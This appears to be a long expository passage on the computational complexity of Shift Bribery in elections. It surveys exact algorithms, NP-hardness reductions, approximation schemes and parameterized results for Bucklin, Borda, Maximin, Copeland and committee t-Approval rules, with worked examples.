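| 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 5, 3 | 1 | 107 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 6, 3 | 1 | 205 |

All four campaigns leave one rival above p. A committee of two allows this, though a single seat would not, so the program picks the campaign that costs 6. The shortcut's plan is in the second row. The cost of 6 is the lowest across all targets, because getting p a seat costs at least 105 with two points and 11 with four.

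The program is fast because it stores only how many rivals it has left above p, without recording which ones. With ten seats, this number ranges from zero to nine. For each rival, the table has at most k × (n + 1) entries, and for each entry the computer tries every number of votes from that rival's group. The groups don't overlap, so they have at most n members in total, which gives at most n + m options over all the rivals. That makes roughly k × n × (n + m) steps for one target and k × n² × (n + m) for all of them. With a thousand voters, ten candidates and three seats, this is about three billion simple steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds.

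The same program works for any committee rule that seats the k candidates with the highest t-Approval scores, whether or not t equals k. It does not work for Chamberlin–Courant rules that use t-Approval scores, because under those rules whether a candidate gets a seat also depends on who else is on the committee.

### Coalitions and minimum support

Many parliaments give seats only to parties that win a minimum share of the vote. *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (2025) studies campaigns for a coalition of parties under this rule. If a campaigner can buy each voter's whole ballot at a fixed price, the problem is polynomial for Plurality with or without the minimum, although the algorithms are sometimes considerably more complicated than for a single party. Shift Bribery for Plurality, which is polynomial for a single party, becomes NP-hard for a coalition when there is a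 minimum.

The difference probably comes from the choice of party. A campaigner who buys a whole ballot pays the same for a vote for any coalition party, so only the number of votes bought from each party's supporters matters. If the price depends on how far a party has to climb in the voter's ranking, the same voter may be cheap to win over for one coalition partner and expensive for another. The campaigner then has to decide which small parties to lift over the threshold and which voters to use for each, and the voters no longer fall into groups that can be dealt with separately.

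### The Bucklin rule

The Bucklin rule applies t-Approval with the smallest t for which some candidate is ranked in the top t positions by more than half the voters. The candidate with the highest t-Approval score wins. In a simplified version, every candidate ranked in the top t by more than half the voters wins.

The campaigner can now change the round in which the election ends. Suppose five voters rank four candidates:

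- Voter 1: a, p, b, c
- Voter 2: a, b, p, c
- Voter 3: a, c, b, p
- Voter 4: b, p, a, c
- Voter 5: c, p, a, b

Candidate a has three first places out of five and wins in round one. If the campaigner moves p above a in voter 1's ranking, a has only two first places and nobody has a majority, so the count goes on to round two, where a and p tie with three supporters each. With unit prices, this campaign costs 1. For p to win in round one, it would need three first places, which would cost 3.

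*Campaign Management under Approval-Driven Voting Rules* (Schlotter, Faliszewski and Elkind, 2015) proved that Shift Bribery can be solved in polynomial time for both versions of the rule. The proof uses the fact that a campaign can delay the end of the election by at most one round. Let r be the round in which the original election ends. Moving p up pushes a rival down by at most one place in any ranking, so a rival with a majority in round r still has one in round r + 1, and the new election ends by then.

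A campaign also doesn't need to end the election much earlier. No rival has a majority before round r, and moving p up never helps a rival, so only p could win in an earlier round. If p would win earlier in the simplified version, the campaigner could instead move p only as far as position r in the same votes. This would cost no more, and p would still win with a majority in round r. In the regular version, a rival might have a larger majority in round r, so it can be worth winning one round earlier, but never two. For example, suppose that a is in the top two for 80 of 100 voters, and that nobody has a majority of first places. The campaigner can either match a's score in round two or collect 51 first places for p and win in round one.

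This leaves two possible rounds for the simplified rule, r and r + 1. To win in round r, p needs a majority in that round, regardless of how many rivals also have one. The campaigner buys the cheapest moves to position r until p has a majority.

To win in round r + 1, p needs a majority in that round, and no rival may have one in round r. Up to two moves are now useful in each vote. Moving p to position r + 1 gives p a point in round r + 1. Moving p one place further, to position r, pushes down the rival there and takes away that rival's point in round r. If p already stands at position r + 1, only the second move is available, and it gives p no new point in round r + 1.

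Schlotter and colleagues group the voters by the rival at position r and use two dynamic programs. For each rival, the first program finds the lowest cost of gaining each possible number of points for p from that rival's group while pushing the rival out of position r often enough to remove the majority. For each voter in turn, it compares leaving p in place, moving p to position r + 1 and moving p to position r. The second program combines these costs and divides the points that p needs among the groups.

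The regular rule is harder when the election ends in round r + 1, because p must then also have at least as many points as every rival in that round. A voter who ranks p below position r + 1 can now help against two rivals, those at positions r and r + 1, so the voters no longer split into a separate group for each rival. Schlotter and colleagues solve this with a minimum-cost circulation, a standard problem of finding the cheapest way to send flow around a network of pipes when some pipes must carry a minimum amount.

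In their network, each unit of flow stands for one vote that the campaign buys. If the voter ranks p below position r + 1, the flow passes through a junction for the rival at position r + 1 and then reaches the voter, at the price of moving p to that position. The flow can then either leave the network, which means p stops at position r + 1, or pass through a junction for the rival at position r, at the extra price of moving p up one more place. If the voter already ranks p at position r + 1, the flow goes directly to the voter, and the campaign pays only for moving p up that one place.

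Each junction for position r must carry a minimum flow large enough to take away that rival's majority in round r. Each junction for position r + 1 must carry enough to bring the rival's score in the later round down to p's final score. Each purchase from a voter who ranks p below position r + 1 adds exactly one point to p's score, so the algorithm fixes the final score in advance by trying every possible number of these purchases. For each number, the cheapest circulation gives the cheapest campaign. Known algorithms find a cheapest circulation in polynomial time, and when all the limits are whole numbers they can find one in whole units, so the campaign never has to buy a fraction of a vote.

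Simpler methods are enough for the two earlier rounds. To win in round r − 1, p only needs a majority, because no rival has one. To win in round r, the algorithm tries every possible final score for p from a bare majority upwards. For each score, it buys the cheapest votes that bring every stronger rival down to that score, then buys the cheapest remaining votes for p, as in the single-winner algorithm for t-Approval.

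The same paper covers Fallback voting, where each voter also marks how many of their top candidates they approve of, and only those candidates can collect the voter's support. Votes are counted as in Bucklin, but if no candidate reaches a majority, the one with the most approvals wins. Shift Bribery doesn't change how many candidates a voter approves of, so moving p into the approved part of a ranking pushes the last approved candidate out. When there is no majority, the problem therefore becomes t-Approval with a different t for each voter, and the same kind of algorithm finds the cheapest campaign. Small changes to the Bucklin algorithms handle the other cases, so Shift Bribery is polynomial for both regular and simplified Fallback voting.

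## Borda scoring with one winner: hard to solve exactly, easy to solve nearly

The algorithms for Plurality and t-Approval depend on each bought vote taking a point from exactly one rival. Under Borda, moving p up ℓ places gives p ℓ points and takes one point from each of the ℓ rivals that p passes. The voters no longer fall into separate groups, one for each rival, because the sets of rivals that p can pass in different votes may overlap. If one voter ranks a, b and c above p and another ranks c, d and e above p, moving p to the top of either vote takes a point from c. The better choice depends on which other rivals also have to lose a point.

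### A covering problem inside the election

Elkind and colleagues proved in 2009 that Shift Bribery for Borda is NP-complete. Their proof, like the one they gave for Swap Bribery, starts from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, which asks whether K of the given teams of three can be chosen so that each of 3K people is in exactly one. Suppose the people are a to f and the given teams are {a, b, c}, {c, d, e} and {d, e, f}. Then K is 2, and the first and last teams solve the problem.

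Each person becomes a rival of p, and each team becomes a voter who ranks its members first, then p, then everyone else:

- Voter 1: a, b, c, p, d, e, f
- Voter 2: c, d, e, p, a, b, f
- Voter 3: d, e, f, p, a, b, c

Voters 4, 5 and 6 have the reverse of these rankings. With seven candidates, a ranking and its reverse together give every candidate six points, so the first six voters give everyone 18. Voter 7 ranks a, b, c, d, e, f, p, and voter 8 ranks f, e, d, c, b, a, p. These two add seven points to each rival and none to p. The election therefore starts with p on 18 points and every rival on 25.

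Voters 1, 2 and 3 each charge 1 to move p up any number of places. The others charge 3, and the budget is 2, so the campaigner can pay at most two of the first three voters. Each payment gives p at most three points, so p can reach at most 24. Every rival must then lose at least one point for p to win.

| Voters paid | p | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
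| 1 and 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| 1 and 3 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 and 3 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 24 |

Only bribing voters 1 and 3 makes p a winner, in a seven-way tie. Their two teams together contain everybody exactly once. Bribing any other pair takes two points from some rivals and none from others.

The same construction works for any number of people and teams. With 3K people, p starts 3K + 1 points behind every rival, and the budget covers K team voters. Moving p up in their votes gives p at most 3K points and takes at most 3K points in total from the rivals. Each of the 3K rivals must lose a point for p to catch up, so the campaign can succeed exactly when some K teams together contain each person once. A fast exact algorithm for Borda campaigns would therefore give fast algorithms for Exact Cover by 3-Sets and every other problem in NP.

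### Do the prices make it hard?

The proof relies on all-or-nothing prices and uses high prices to keep the campaigner away from voters 4 to 8. Two later proofs show that the problem remains hard with simpler prices.

Bredereck and colleagues give a reduction from Set Cover, where k sets must together contain n people. With unit prices, a campaigner could buy part of a set's vote, for instance by moving p past only one person in the set. To prevent this, they add harmless candidates to each set's vote so that p always starts n + 1 places below the top, and they put an extra rival, d, in first place. The budget is k(n + 1) unit shifts, and d starts k(n + 1) + k points ahead of p. Even if p gains a point from every shift, d must still lose k points, one each time p passes d. Candidate p can pass d only by climbing all n + 1 places in a set's vote, because in every other vote d is either already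 below p or out of reach. The campaigner must therefore spend the whole budget moving p to the top of exactly k of these votes. The candidates representing people start k(n + 1) + 1 points ahead of p, so each must lose a point, which means the k chosen sets must contain them all.

In 2019, Faliszewski and colleagues proved that the problem is also NP-hard when every voter charges the same fee however far p moves. The proof can't use high fees to rule out voters, so it makes some votes yield fewer points instead. It starts from the problem of placing cameras at k junctions so that every street has one at an end, in towns where exactly three streets meet at each junction. Each street becomes a rival candidate, and each junction becomes two voters, who rank its three streets just above p and a long list of minor candidates above those. By moving to the top of such a vote, p passes the whole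 list and gains more points than any other vote could give. Even with the full gain from k of these votes, p ends one point below every street's starting score. For p to win, each street must therefore lose at least one point, so at least one of its two junctions must have a camera.

### Paying at most twice the minimum

Elkind and colleagues also found a fast algorithm whose campaign never costs more than twice the cheapest one. It uses a bound on the number of shifts p needs. Suppose the cheapest successful plan uses K unit shifts. They give p exactly K points and take at most K from any rival, so no rival can have started more than 2K points ahead. Any 2K unit shifts then make p a winner, wherever the campaigner buys them, because p's gain closes the gap. If fewer than 2K shifts are available, p can move to the top of every ranking.

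Buying the cheapest 2K shifts at once could be ruinous, though. The K shifts in the best plan might cost 1 each while every other shift costs 1,000. The algorithm therefore buys in two stages:

1. Buy the cheapest K unit shifts. The best plan also contains K shifts, so this costs no more than the best plan.
2. Count the shifts that this purchase shares with the best plan, and call the number j. Buy the cheapest K − j further shifts.

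If the campaigner had made only the j shared shifts, the other K − j shifts of the best plan would make p win, so by the bound above, any 2(K − j) shifts would too. The first stage has already made K − j shifts besides the shared ones, so any K − j more are enough for p to win.

The second stage also costs no more than the best plan. The best plan contains K − j shifts that the first stage missed, and these are still available, so the cheapest K − j further shifts cost no more than they do. The two stages together therefore cost at most twice the minimum.

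The campaigner doesn't know K or j in advance, but a computer can try every pair of values, recount the votes for each and keep the cheapest plan that works. For each pair, it has to find the cheapest way to buy a given number of shifts. Let f(i, q) be the lowest cost of making q unit shifts in the first i votes. Then

f(i + 1, q) = the minimum over ℓ of f(i, q − ℓ) + πᵢ₊₁(ℓ)

where ℓ is the number of places that p moves up in the next vote. With convex prices, even this table is unnecessary. Bredereck and colleagues observe that the algorithm then amounts to buying the cheapest available unit shift again and again until p wins.

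In the three-voter election with four candidates, the Borda scores are 8 for a, 6 for b, 3 for p and 1 for c. With unit prices, the best plan uses three shifts, two of which move p past a. All sets of three shifts cost the same, so the first stage may choose a set that moves p past a only once, which leaves a ahead of p by 7 points to 6. Any fourth shift then gives p at least a tie, for a total cost of 4 instead of 3.

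In other elections the algorithm's cost can come close to its limit of twice the minimum. Suppose a leads p by 100 points and no other rival matters. Fifty voters rank a directly above p and charge 100 to swap the two, while 100 voters charge 99 to move p past some weak candidate. Every other shift is far more expensive. The best plan pays the fifty voters to swap a and p. Each swap narrows the gap by two points, so the plan costs 5,000. The algorithm always chooses the shifts that cost 99. Each narrows the gap by only one point, so it needs all 100 of them and spends 9,900.

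A guarantee of 2 is still much better than the covering problem alone would suggest. Elkind and colleagues compare their method with an algorithm by Caragiannis and others for Dodgson's rule, which asks how many swaps a candidate needs to beat every rival head to head. That algorithm makes p pass each rival a required number of times, and it can use more swaps than the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For Dodgson's rule, no fast algorithm does substantially better unless P = NP. In a Borda campaign, every shift also gives p a point, which narrows the gap to all the rivals at once, so even a campaign that passes the wrong rivals makes progress.

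### From Borda to any scoring rule

A scoring rule, such as Borda or t-Approval, gives a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking. In 2010, Elkind and Faliszewski extended the factor-2 guarantee to all scoring rules. They counted the points p gains instead of unit shifts, because one shift may be worth seven points and another none. If the best plan raises p's score by q, any plan that raises it by 2q makes p a winner.

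The algorithm spends two sums of money in turn, each time buying as many points for p as the sum allows. It tries every pair of sums and keeps the cheapest plan that makes p win. When prices are large numbers, there are too many pairs to try, so the algorithm rounds the prices, which raises the approximation factor slightly, from 2 to 2 + ε.

A further trick restores the factor of exactly 2. With n voters, the largest single payment in the cheapest plan is at least 1/n of the plan's total cost. The algorithm tries every possible choice for this payment, makes it, and runs the approximate method on the rest of the campaign. The guarantee allows spending twice the amount of this payment, but the algorithm pays it only once. If ε is 1/n, the saving covers the loss from rounding.

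The result also holds for weighted voters, for whom the exact problem is hard even under Plurality. Elkind and Faliszewski considered a one-stage method that spends a single sum as well as possible. Its plan is never cheaper than the two-stage method's and sometimes costs almost twice as much. They did not know whether the one-stage method, like the two-stage one, always finds a plan that costs at most twice the minimum.

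### When a few unit shifts are enough

Borda campaigns that need only a few unit shifts are much easier to plan exactly. After K unit shifts, p has exactly K more points, whichever votes the campaigner chose. Any rival who started more than K points ahead must therefore lose at least the excess over K. Each shift takes one point from one rival, so a campaign of K shifts can succeed only if at most K rivals started that far ahead. Under k-Borda, some of these rivals may stay ahead, because p needs only a committee seat.

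Faliszewski and colleagues express the limits on K with two quantities. The first, max-diff, is the gap between p and the leading rival. The second depends on a number of shifts k:

sum-diff(k) = the sum, over all rivals c, of max(0, score(c) − score(p) − k)

The quantity sum-diff(k) is the total number of points that the rivals must lose for p to win if p gains k points. A campaign with K unit shifts can succeed only if sum-diff(K) is at most K.

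K also lies between half of max-diff and max-diff. It is at least half of max-diff because each shift narrows the gap to the leader by at most two points. It is at most max-diff because that many shifts bring p up to the leader's original score, so a longer plan can stop there without costing more.

In the four-candidate election, max-diff is 5, so K is at least 3 and at most 5. The other quantity gives the same lower limit:

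| Unit shifts k | Points a must lose | Points b must lose | sum-diff(k) | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Sum-diff is more useful than max-diff when there are many strong rivals. If ten rivals each lead p by ten points, max-diff shows only that the campaign needs between five and ten shifts. Nine shifts would give p nine points and take nine from the rivals in total, but each of the ten rivals would have to lose at least one point. The campaign therefore needs exactly ten shifts.

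Passing this test does not guarantee that p can win. In the election built from three teams, six unit shifts leave each of the six rivals with one point to lose, so sum-diff(6) is 6 and the test allows a campaign. The result would be the same for a list of teams with no solution, because the scores show how many points each rival must lose but not whether the rankings let p take them.

Bredereck and colleagues used the limit on the number of relevant rivals to design a fixed-parameter algorithm that works for any prices, with the number of unit shifts as the parameter. For each possible number of shifts k, the algorithm first finds the rivals who must lose points. If moving p up the same number of places passes the same relevant rivals in two different votes, the two purchases have the same effect and differ only in price. So for every set of relevant rivals and every distance, the algorithm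 keeps only the k cheapest voters.

At most 2ᵏ × (k + 1) × k voters remain, however large the electorate is. A campaign of k shifts involves at most k of these voters, so the algorithm can try all combinations in about (2ᵏ × (k + 1) × k)ᵏ steps, times a polynomial in the input size. For three shifts, that is at most 96 voters and about 885,000 combinations. For five, it is at most 960 voters and about 8 × 10¹⁴ combinations, which is impractical.

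The 2019 algorithm by Faliszewski and colleagues is far faster. It goes through the voters one at a time and records only how many points each relevant rival has lost so far, up to the number required. If the rivals must lose d₁, d₂, … points, there are (d₁ + 1) × (d₂ + 1) × … combinations to record. Since d + 1 is never more than 2ᵈ and the required losses total at most k, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations, or 32 for five shifts.

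K isn't known in advance, so the algorithm tries every k up to max-diff, which can be as large as 2K. Its running time is therefore 2^O(K) times a polynomial in the input size. The earlier algorithm's exponent grows with K².

*On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) shows that counting the successful campaigns is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of shifts if the prices are not too large, although in general counting them is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

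Other small parameters help less. When the parameter is the number of voters bribed, the problem is W[2]-hard for every family of prices that Bredereck and colleagues consider, because their reduction from Set Cover turns k sets into k bribed voters. The effect of a small budget depends on the prices. If every unit shift costs at least 1, as with unit prices, a budget of B buys at most B shifts, so the few-shifts algorithm applies. With all-or-nothing prices, a budget of k can pay for k long moves, and the problem is again W[2]-hard. When the parameter is the total number of voters, the problem is W[1]-hard for unit prices.

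### Getting within any chosen margin

A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) finds a campaign that costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any margin ε > 0 the user chooses. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed ε, but a smaller ε may make it much slower. In 2010, Elkind and Faliszewski did not know whether any fast algorithm for Borda could guarantee a cost within a factor smaller than 2 of the minimum. Faliszewski and colleagues answered this in 2019 with the first PTAS for Shift Bribery under scoring rules.

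With unit prices, a campaigner can catch most rivals by making a few more shifts than the minimum. Suppose the best plan uses K shifts and the campaigner makes (1 + ε)K. Candidate p then gains (1 + ε)K points, enough to catch every rival who started no further ahead than that, whichever shifts the campaigner buys.

Only the rivals who started further ahead need to be handled individually. Each one adds more than εK to sum-diff(K), which is at most K, so there are fewer than 1/ε such rivals. With a margin of 10%, there are at most nine, even if the election has hundreds of candidates.

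For each possible K, the algorithm uses the same kind of table as the few-shifts method to find at most K shifts that bring these rivals down to the score p will have after K shifts. It then adds arbitrary shifts until the total reaches (1 + ε)K.

The table can still be very large. If K is 1,000 and nine rivals must each lose about 111 points, it has to cover about 3 × 10¹⁸ combinations. The running time is polynomial for any fixed ε, but the degree of the polynomial grows as ε shrinks.

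When K is large, Faliszewski and colleagues avoid large tables by using linear programming, a standard way to find the lowest cost that satisfies a list of linear conditions. Linear programs can be solved quickly if the unknowns may be fractions. Here the unknowns are how far p moves up in each vote, and a fraction means that the campaigner buys part of a unit shift.

The allowance is now √K extra shifts. Only rivals who started more than K + √K points ahead still need to lose points. There are at most √K of them, because a successful campaign of K shifts must take more than √K points from each and takes at most K points in total. The linear program finds K or fewer shifts, some of them fractional, that take enough points from these rivals.

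A campaign cannot buy half a shift, so the algorithm has to remove the fractions. It can do so cheaply because a linear program always has a best solution at a corner of the region its conditions allow. At a corner, as many conditions must be met exactly as there are unknowns. A voter with only whole shifts supplies enough of these conditions for their own unknowns, while a voter with fractional shifts falls at least one short. The conditions on the rivals who need care, one per rival, have to make up the shortage, so at most √K voters can have fractional shifts.

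The algorithm rounds these fractions down. Each rival regains less than one point per affected voter, so no rival regains more than √K points in total. The √K extra shifts give p enough points to make up for this. The finished campaign uses at most K + √K shifts, which is 1% above the minimum if K is 10,000 and 10% if K is 100.

Together, the two methods form an efficient approximation scheme, or EPTAS, in which the degree of the polynomial does not depend on ε. If max-diff is at least 2/ε², then K is at least 1/ε² and √K is at most εK, so linear programming is accurate enough. If max-diff is smaller, K is also small, and the size of the table depends only on ε. For a margin of 10%, the algorithm switches methods when max-diff reaches 200. Below 200, the table may have to cover several hundred billion combinations of lost points, but this number does not grow with the size of the election.

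An approximation scheme for Borda with general prices cannot run in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε unless P = NP. In the election built from teams, the prices are whole numbers and the budget is K, so such a scheme with ε = 1/(2K) would find a campaign within the budget whenever one exists. The same calculation rules out an EPTAS for all-or-nothing prices under the usual assumptions, because an EPTAS with ε = 1/(2B) would solve the problem exactly in fixed-parameter time for the budget B, and that problem is W[2]-hard.

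### Arbitrary prices and the cost of precision

With arbitrary prices, a campaign can't simply add a few shifts at the end, because the next one might cost more than all the others together. Faliszewski and colleagues still obtained a PTAS, and it works for any scoring rule, even if each voter has a different points table. It therefore covers weighted voters too. The central part uses two linear programs:

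1. Solve a linear program for the whole election, allowing fractional purchases. This costs no more than the best real campaign.
2. Multiply every fraction by 1 + ε, but never let it exceed 1. This raises the cost by at most a factor of 1 + ε. Keep the purchases that have reached 1.
3. Find the rivals who would still be ahead if p got points for every fraction but the rivals lost points only through complete purchases. Solve a second linear program that keeps the complete purchases, gives p at least as many points as before, and makes p catch these remaining rivals.
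4. Round every fraction in the second solution up to a complete purchase.

Again, fewer than 1/ε rivals remain in step 3. Suppose p gained X points in step 1 from purchases still incomplete after step 2. Step 2 adds at least εX points to p's score. A rival can remain ahead only if it had lost more than εX points through the incomplete purchases, because those losses no longer count. But each point p gains from a shift is lost by one rival, so the rivals together lost X points through these purchases, and fewer than 1/ε of them can have lost more than εX each.

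The second program has only one condition for each remaining rival and one for p's score, besides the conditions that describe each voter's ranking. A corner solution therefore leaves fewer than 1 + 1/ε voters with fractions. Completing their purchases costs at most the highest price in the election, P, for each voter. If the cheapest campaign costs OPT, the total is at most

(1 + ε) × OPT + (1 + 1/ε) × P

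This result is very good for a campaign with many small payments. Suppose the cheapest campaign costs 1,000,000 and no voter charges more than 100. With ε = 0.01, the total cost is at most 1,010,000 + 101 × 100 = 1,020,100, about 2% above the minimum.

If a few payments make up much of the cost, the second term can be too large. The full PTAS therefore tries every choice for the 8/ε² most expensive payments in the best campaign. With these fixed, each remaining payment is at most a tiny share of the total, and the two linear programs can solve the rest with an error of at most εOPT.

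This last step makes the scheme impractical. For a margin of 10%, it tries every group of 800 voters, which is an exhaustive search if the election has fewer voters than that. Even for a margin of 50%, it tries every group of 32, and an election with a thousand voters has more than 10⁶⁰ such groups. The PTAS shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve any fixed ratio above 1, but a campaigner would probably do better with the two linear programs alone or the two-stage purchase.

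When every voter charges the same flat fee, Faliszewski and colleagues suggest a much simpler method, which they think may be more practical than the PTAS. Starting with the voters who rank p lowest, the campaigner pays voters to move p to the top of their votes until p wins. Once no unpaid voter ranks p below second, the campaigner pays those who rank p second, starting with the voters whose favourite has the most points. The cost is at most 1.5 times the minimum, plus one fee.

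There is a cheapest campaign that pays every voter who ranks p below some position i, and perhaps some of the voters who rank p exactly at i. This is because replacing a paid voter with an unpaid one who ranks p lower gives p at least one more point, and no rival regains more than one point. The simple method can therefore go wrong only in choosing among the voters at position i.

Suppose the cheapest campaign pays w of these voters. Each payment gives p i − 1 points and takes at most one from any rival, so p started at most i × w points behind. The simple method also gains i − 1 points per payment, so it needs at most i × w/(i − 1) payments, rounded up, to close the gap. For i ≥ 3, the ratio i/(i − 1) is at most 1.5, which it reaches at i = 3. When i = 2, p has only one rival to pass in each vote, and paying the strongest rival's supporters first is optimal.

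## Single-winner rules that use pairwise contests or elimination rounds

The fast approximation methods for Borda rely on every unit shift giving p a point against all rivals at once. But under rules based on head-to-head contests, when p passes a rival in one vote, p gains a vote only in the contest against that rival.

The Maximin score of a candidate is the number of votes the candidate receives in their worst head-to-head contest. The Copeland rule gives a candidate one point for every contest they win and α points for every tie, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Under both rules, the candidate with the highest score wins. Suppose seven voters rank three candidates, best first:

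- Three voters: a, b, p
- Two voters: b, p, a
- Two voters: a, p, b

| Candidate | Votes against a | Votes against b | Votes against p | Maximin | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| b | 2 | – | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| p | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 0 |

With unit prices, p needs two shifts under Copeland, one past a in each of the last two votes. Then p beats a by four votes to three, a beats b, b beats p, and all three candidates tie on one point. Only one of these shifts would change no score, because a would still beat p by four votes to three.

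Under Maximin, the same two shifts are not enough. They reduce a to three votes in its worst contest, but p still has only two votes against b. A third shift, moving p past b in one of the first three votes, raises p's score to three, which ties it with a.

To beat both rivals head to head, p needs a fourth shift, again past b. A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest number of unit shifts that makes the candidate beat everyone else head to head, so p's score is 4. The score is named after Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), whose 1876 voting system elects the candidate with the lowest score. Finding that candidate is NP-hard.

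### Maximin as a covering problem

Elkind and colleagues proved in 2009 that Shift Bribery is NP-complete for both Maximin and Copeland. For Maximin, they again start from Exact Cover by 3-Sets. In the earlier example, with six people, a to f, and the teams {a, b, c}, {c, d, e} and {d, e, f}, each person becomes a rival of p, and r and t are two further rivals. Each team becomes a voter who ranks t first, then the team's three members, then p, then the other people, and r last. Each of these voters charges 1 to move p any distance, and the budget is 2.

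The other eleven voters are all too expensive to pay. The current winner, r, has seven votes in its worst contest. Candidate p has seven votes against r, six against each person and five against t. The campaign cannot lower r's score, because the three affordable voters already rank p above r. So p needs seven votes in every contest, which means two more against t and one more against each person.

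To gain two votes against t, the campaign must pay two team voters to move p to the top. Candidate p then also passes the members of those two teams, which is enough only if the teams together contain all six people. Only the first and last teams do, so their voters are the only pair that works.

For a campaigner who can accept a more expensive plan, Elkind and Faliszewski gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose cost exceeds the minimum by at most a factor proportional to log m. It tries every possible final score q for p. For each one, it works out how many more times p must pass each rival:

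1. Candidate p must have at least q votes against every rival.
2. Any rival whose Maximin score is above q must end with at most q votes against p. Moving p cannot change the contests between other candidates, so there is no other way to bring that rival down.

In the seven-voter election with a target of three, p needs one more vote against b and two more against a, so the campaign takes three shifts. To meet such requirements cheaply, Elkind and Faliszewski use the algorithm by Caragiannis and others for Dodgson scores.

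A simple greedy method shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose p still needs R passes in total, and the cheapest campaign costs OPT. The purchases in that campaign that p has not yet made supply all R passes between them, so at least one of them costs no more than OPT/R per useful pass. A campaigner who always buys the best value per useful pass therefore spends at most

OPT × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/R)

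The factor is about 3.3 for 15 passes and about 7.5 for 1,000. The bound that Elkind and Faliszewski use depends only on the number of candidates.

No polynomial-time algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor unless P = NP. Elkind and Faliszewski note that the hardness proof can start from Set Cover instead. One way is to remove t from the election above. Candidate p then has to pass each person only once, and each payment moves p past the members of one team. The cheapest campaign is the smallest collection of teams that together contain everybody, so the known limits on approximating Set Cover apply directly.

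The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of unit shifts, k, for any prices. Once the target score is fixed, the campaigner knows which rivals p must pass, and k shifts can deal with at most k of them, so Bredereck and colleagues can use the same method as for Borda. When the parameter is the number of voters bribed, the problem is W[2]-hard, as it is for Borda.

### Copeland, where most shifts count for nothing

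Under Copeland, shifts matter only if they change the result of a contest. If 40 of 101 voters prefer p to a, then p needs 11 more votes to beat a, and the first ten do not change either candidate's score. A campaign that spreads its shifts over many rivals may gain nothing, so the campaigner has to decide which contests to win.

Elkind and Faliszewski gave an algorithm that costs at most m times the minimum. It treats every comparison between p and a rival in a voter's ranking as a separate purchase. Each purchase costs as much as moving p up past that rival but changes only that comparison, so the contests no longer interact. For each possible final score, the algorithm buys the cheapest comparisons that bring stronger rivals down to that score, and a dynamic program chooses the cheapest further contests for p to win.

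The algorithm then turns these purchases into real shifts by moving p, in each vote, past the most distant rival for whom it bought a comparison. This costs no more than the separate purchases, and passing extra rivals along the way cannot hurt p.

The algorithm can overpay because buying comparisons separately exaggerates the cost of long moves. If a voter would move p past ten rivals for a flat fee of 5, the algorithm prices that move at 50. When p needs one more vote against each of the ten, it may pay ten other voters 4 each and spend 40 instead of 5. Elkind and colleagues found that Borda and Maximin also become easy when a campaign can buy comparisons separately. They suggested that the problem may be hard mainly because voters have rankings, rather than because of how particular voting rules are designed.

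### Finding a dense group in a network

Faliszewski and colleagues showed in 2019 that Shift Bribery is hard to approximate even roughly under the Copeland rule. Their proof starts from Densest k-Subgraph, the problem of choosing k people from a network so that they have as many links as possible among them.

Every link in the network becomes a rival of p. Every person becomes a voter who ranks the rivals for their own links first and p next. Each of these voters charges 1 to move p any distance. All other voters are too expensive to bribe, and their votes make p lose to every link's rival by three votes and trail the leader by t points. No affordable shift can change the leader's score.

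Before the campaign, p loses to each link by three votes. If p passes a link in one vote, p still loses by one, but passing it in two votes makes p win by one. The only affordable voters who rank a link above p are the two people it connects, so the campaign has to pay both. To gain t points, the campaign must therefore pay a group of people with at least t links among them.

If t is 3, three people who all know one another are enough, at a cost of 3. A chain of four people, in which each knows the next, costs 4, and three separate pairs cost 6. Deciding whether k payments can win k(k − 1)/2 contests is the same as deciding whether some k people all know one another. This is the clique problem, so the construction also proves that the exact problem is NP-hard.

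Suppose a fast algorithm always found a campaign at most three times as expensive as the cheapest one. If some ten people have t links among them, the algorithm would find a group of at most 30 people with at least t links. Ten people chosen at random from 30 include both ends of any given link with probability (10 × 9)/(30 × 29), or about 10%, so some group of ten has at least t/10 links. In general, a fast algorithm with approximation ratio τ for Copeland campaigns gives one with ratio about τ² for Densest k-Subgraph.

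Researchers generally believe that no fast algorithm for Densest k-Subgraph can guarantee a ratio below some fixed power of the network's size, but nobody has proved this. The proven limits rest on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. One is the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that no algorithm solves 3SAT in subexponential time. 3SAT is the problem of setting yes-or-no variables so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition offers three alternatives.

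Under ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm for Copeland can guarantee a ratio of

N^(1/(log log N)^c)

for some constant c > 0, where N is the number of voters times the number of candidates. This expression eventually exceeds every fixed power of log N, so a logarithmic guarantee like the one for Maximin is out of reach. A stronger assumption, Gap-ETH, states that subexponential algorithms cannot even distinguish lists whose conditions can all hold from lists where a fixed share must always fail. It rules out every ratio N^f(N) in which f(N) tends to zero. The same limits apply to unit prices, whereas for Borda a polynomial-time algorithm can come within any fixed margin of the minimum, whatever the prices.

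To carry the proof over to unit prices, Faliszewski and colleagues insert filler candidates directly above p in every vote. Candidate p beats the fillers anyway, so passing them gains nothing. In a network of 100 people, each affordable vote has 100 fillers, and moving p to the top of it costs between 100 and 199. The other votes have so many fillers that passing them all would cost more than any sensible campaign would spend.

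### Few unit shifts do not help under Copeland

Under Copeland, the scores do not determine which rivals p has to pass. For example, p may need four more points and have hundreds of contests in which to win them. Bredereck and colleagues proved that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of unit shifts, for both unit prices and all-or-nothing prices.

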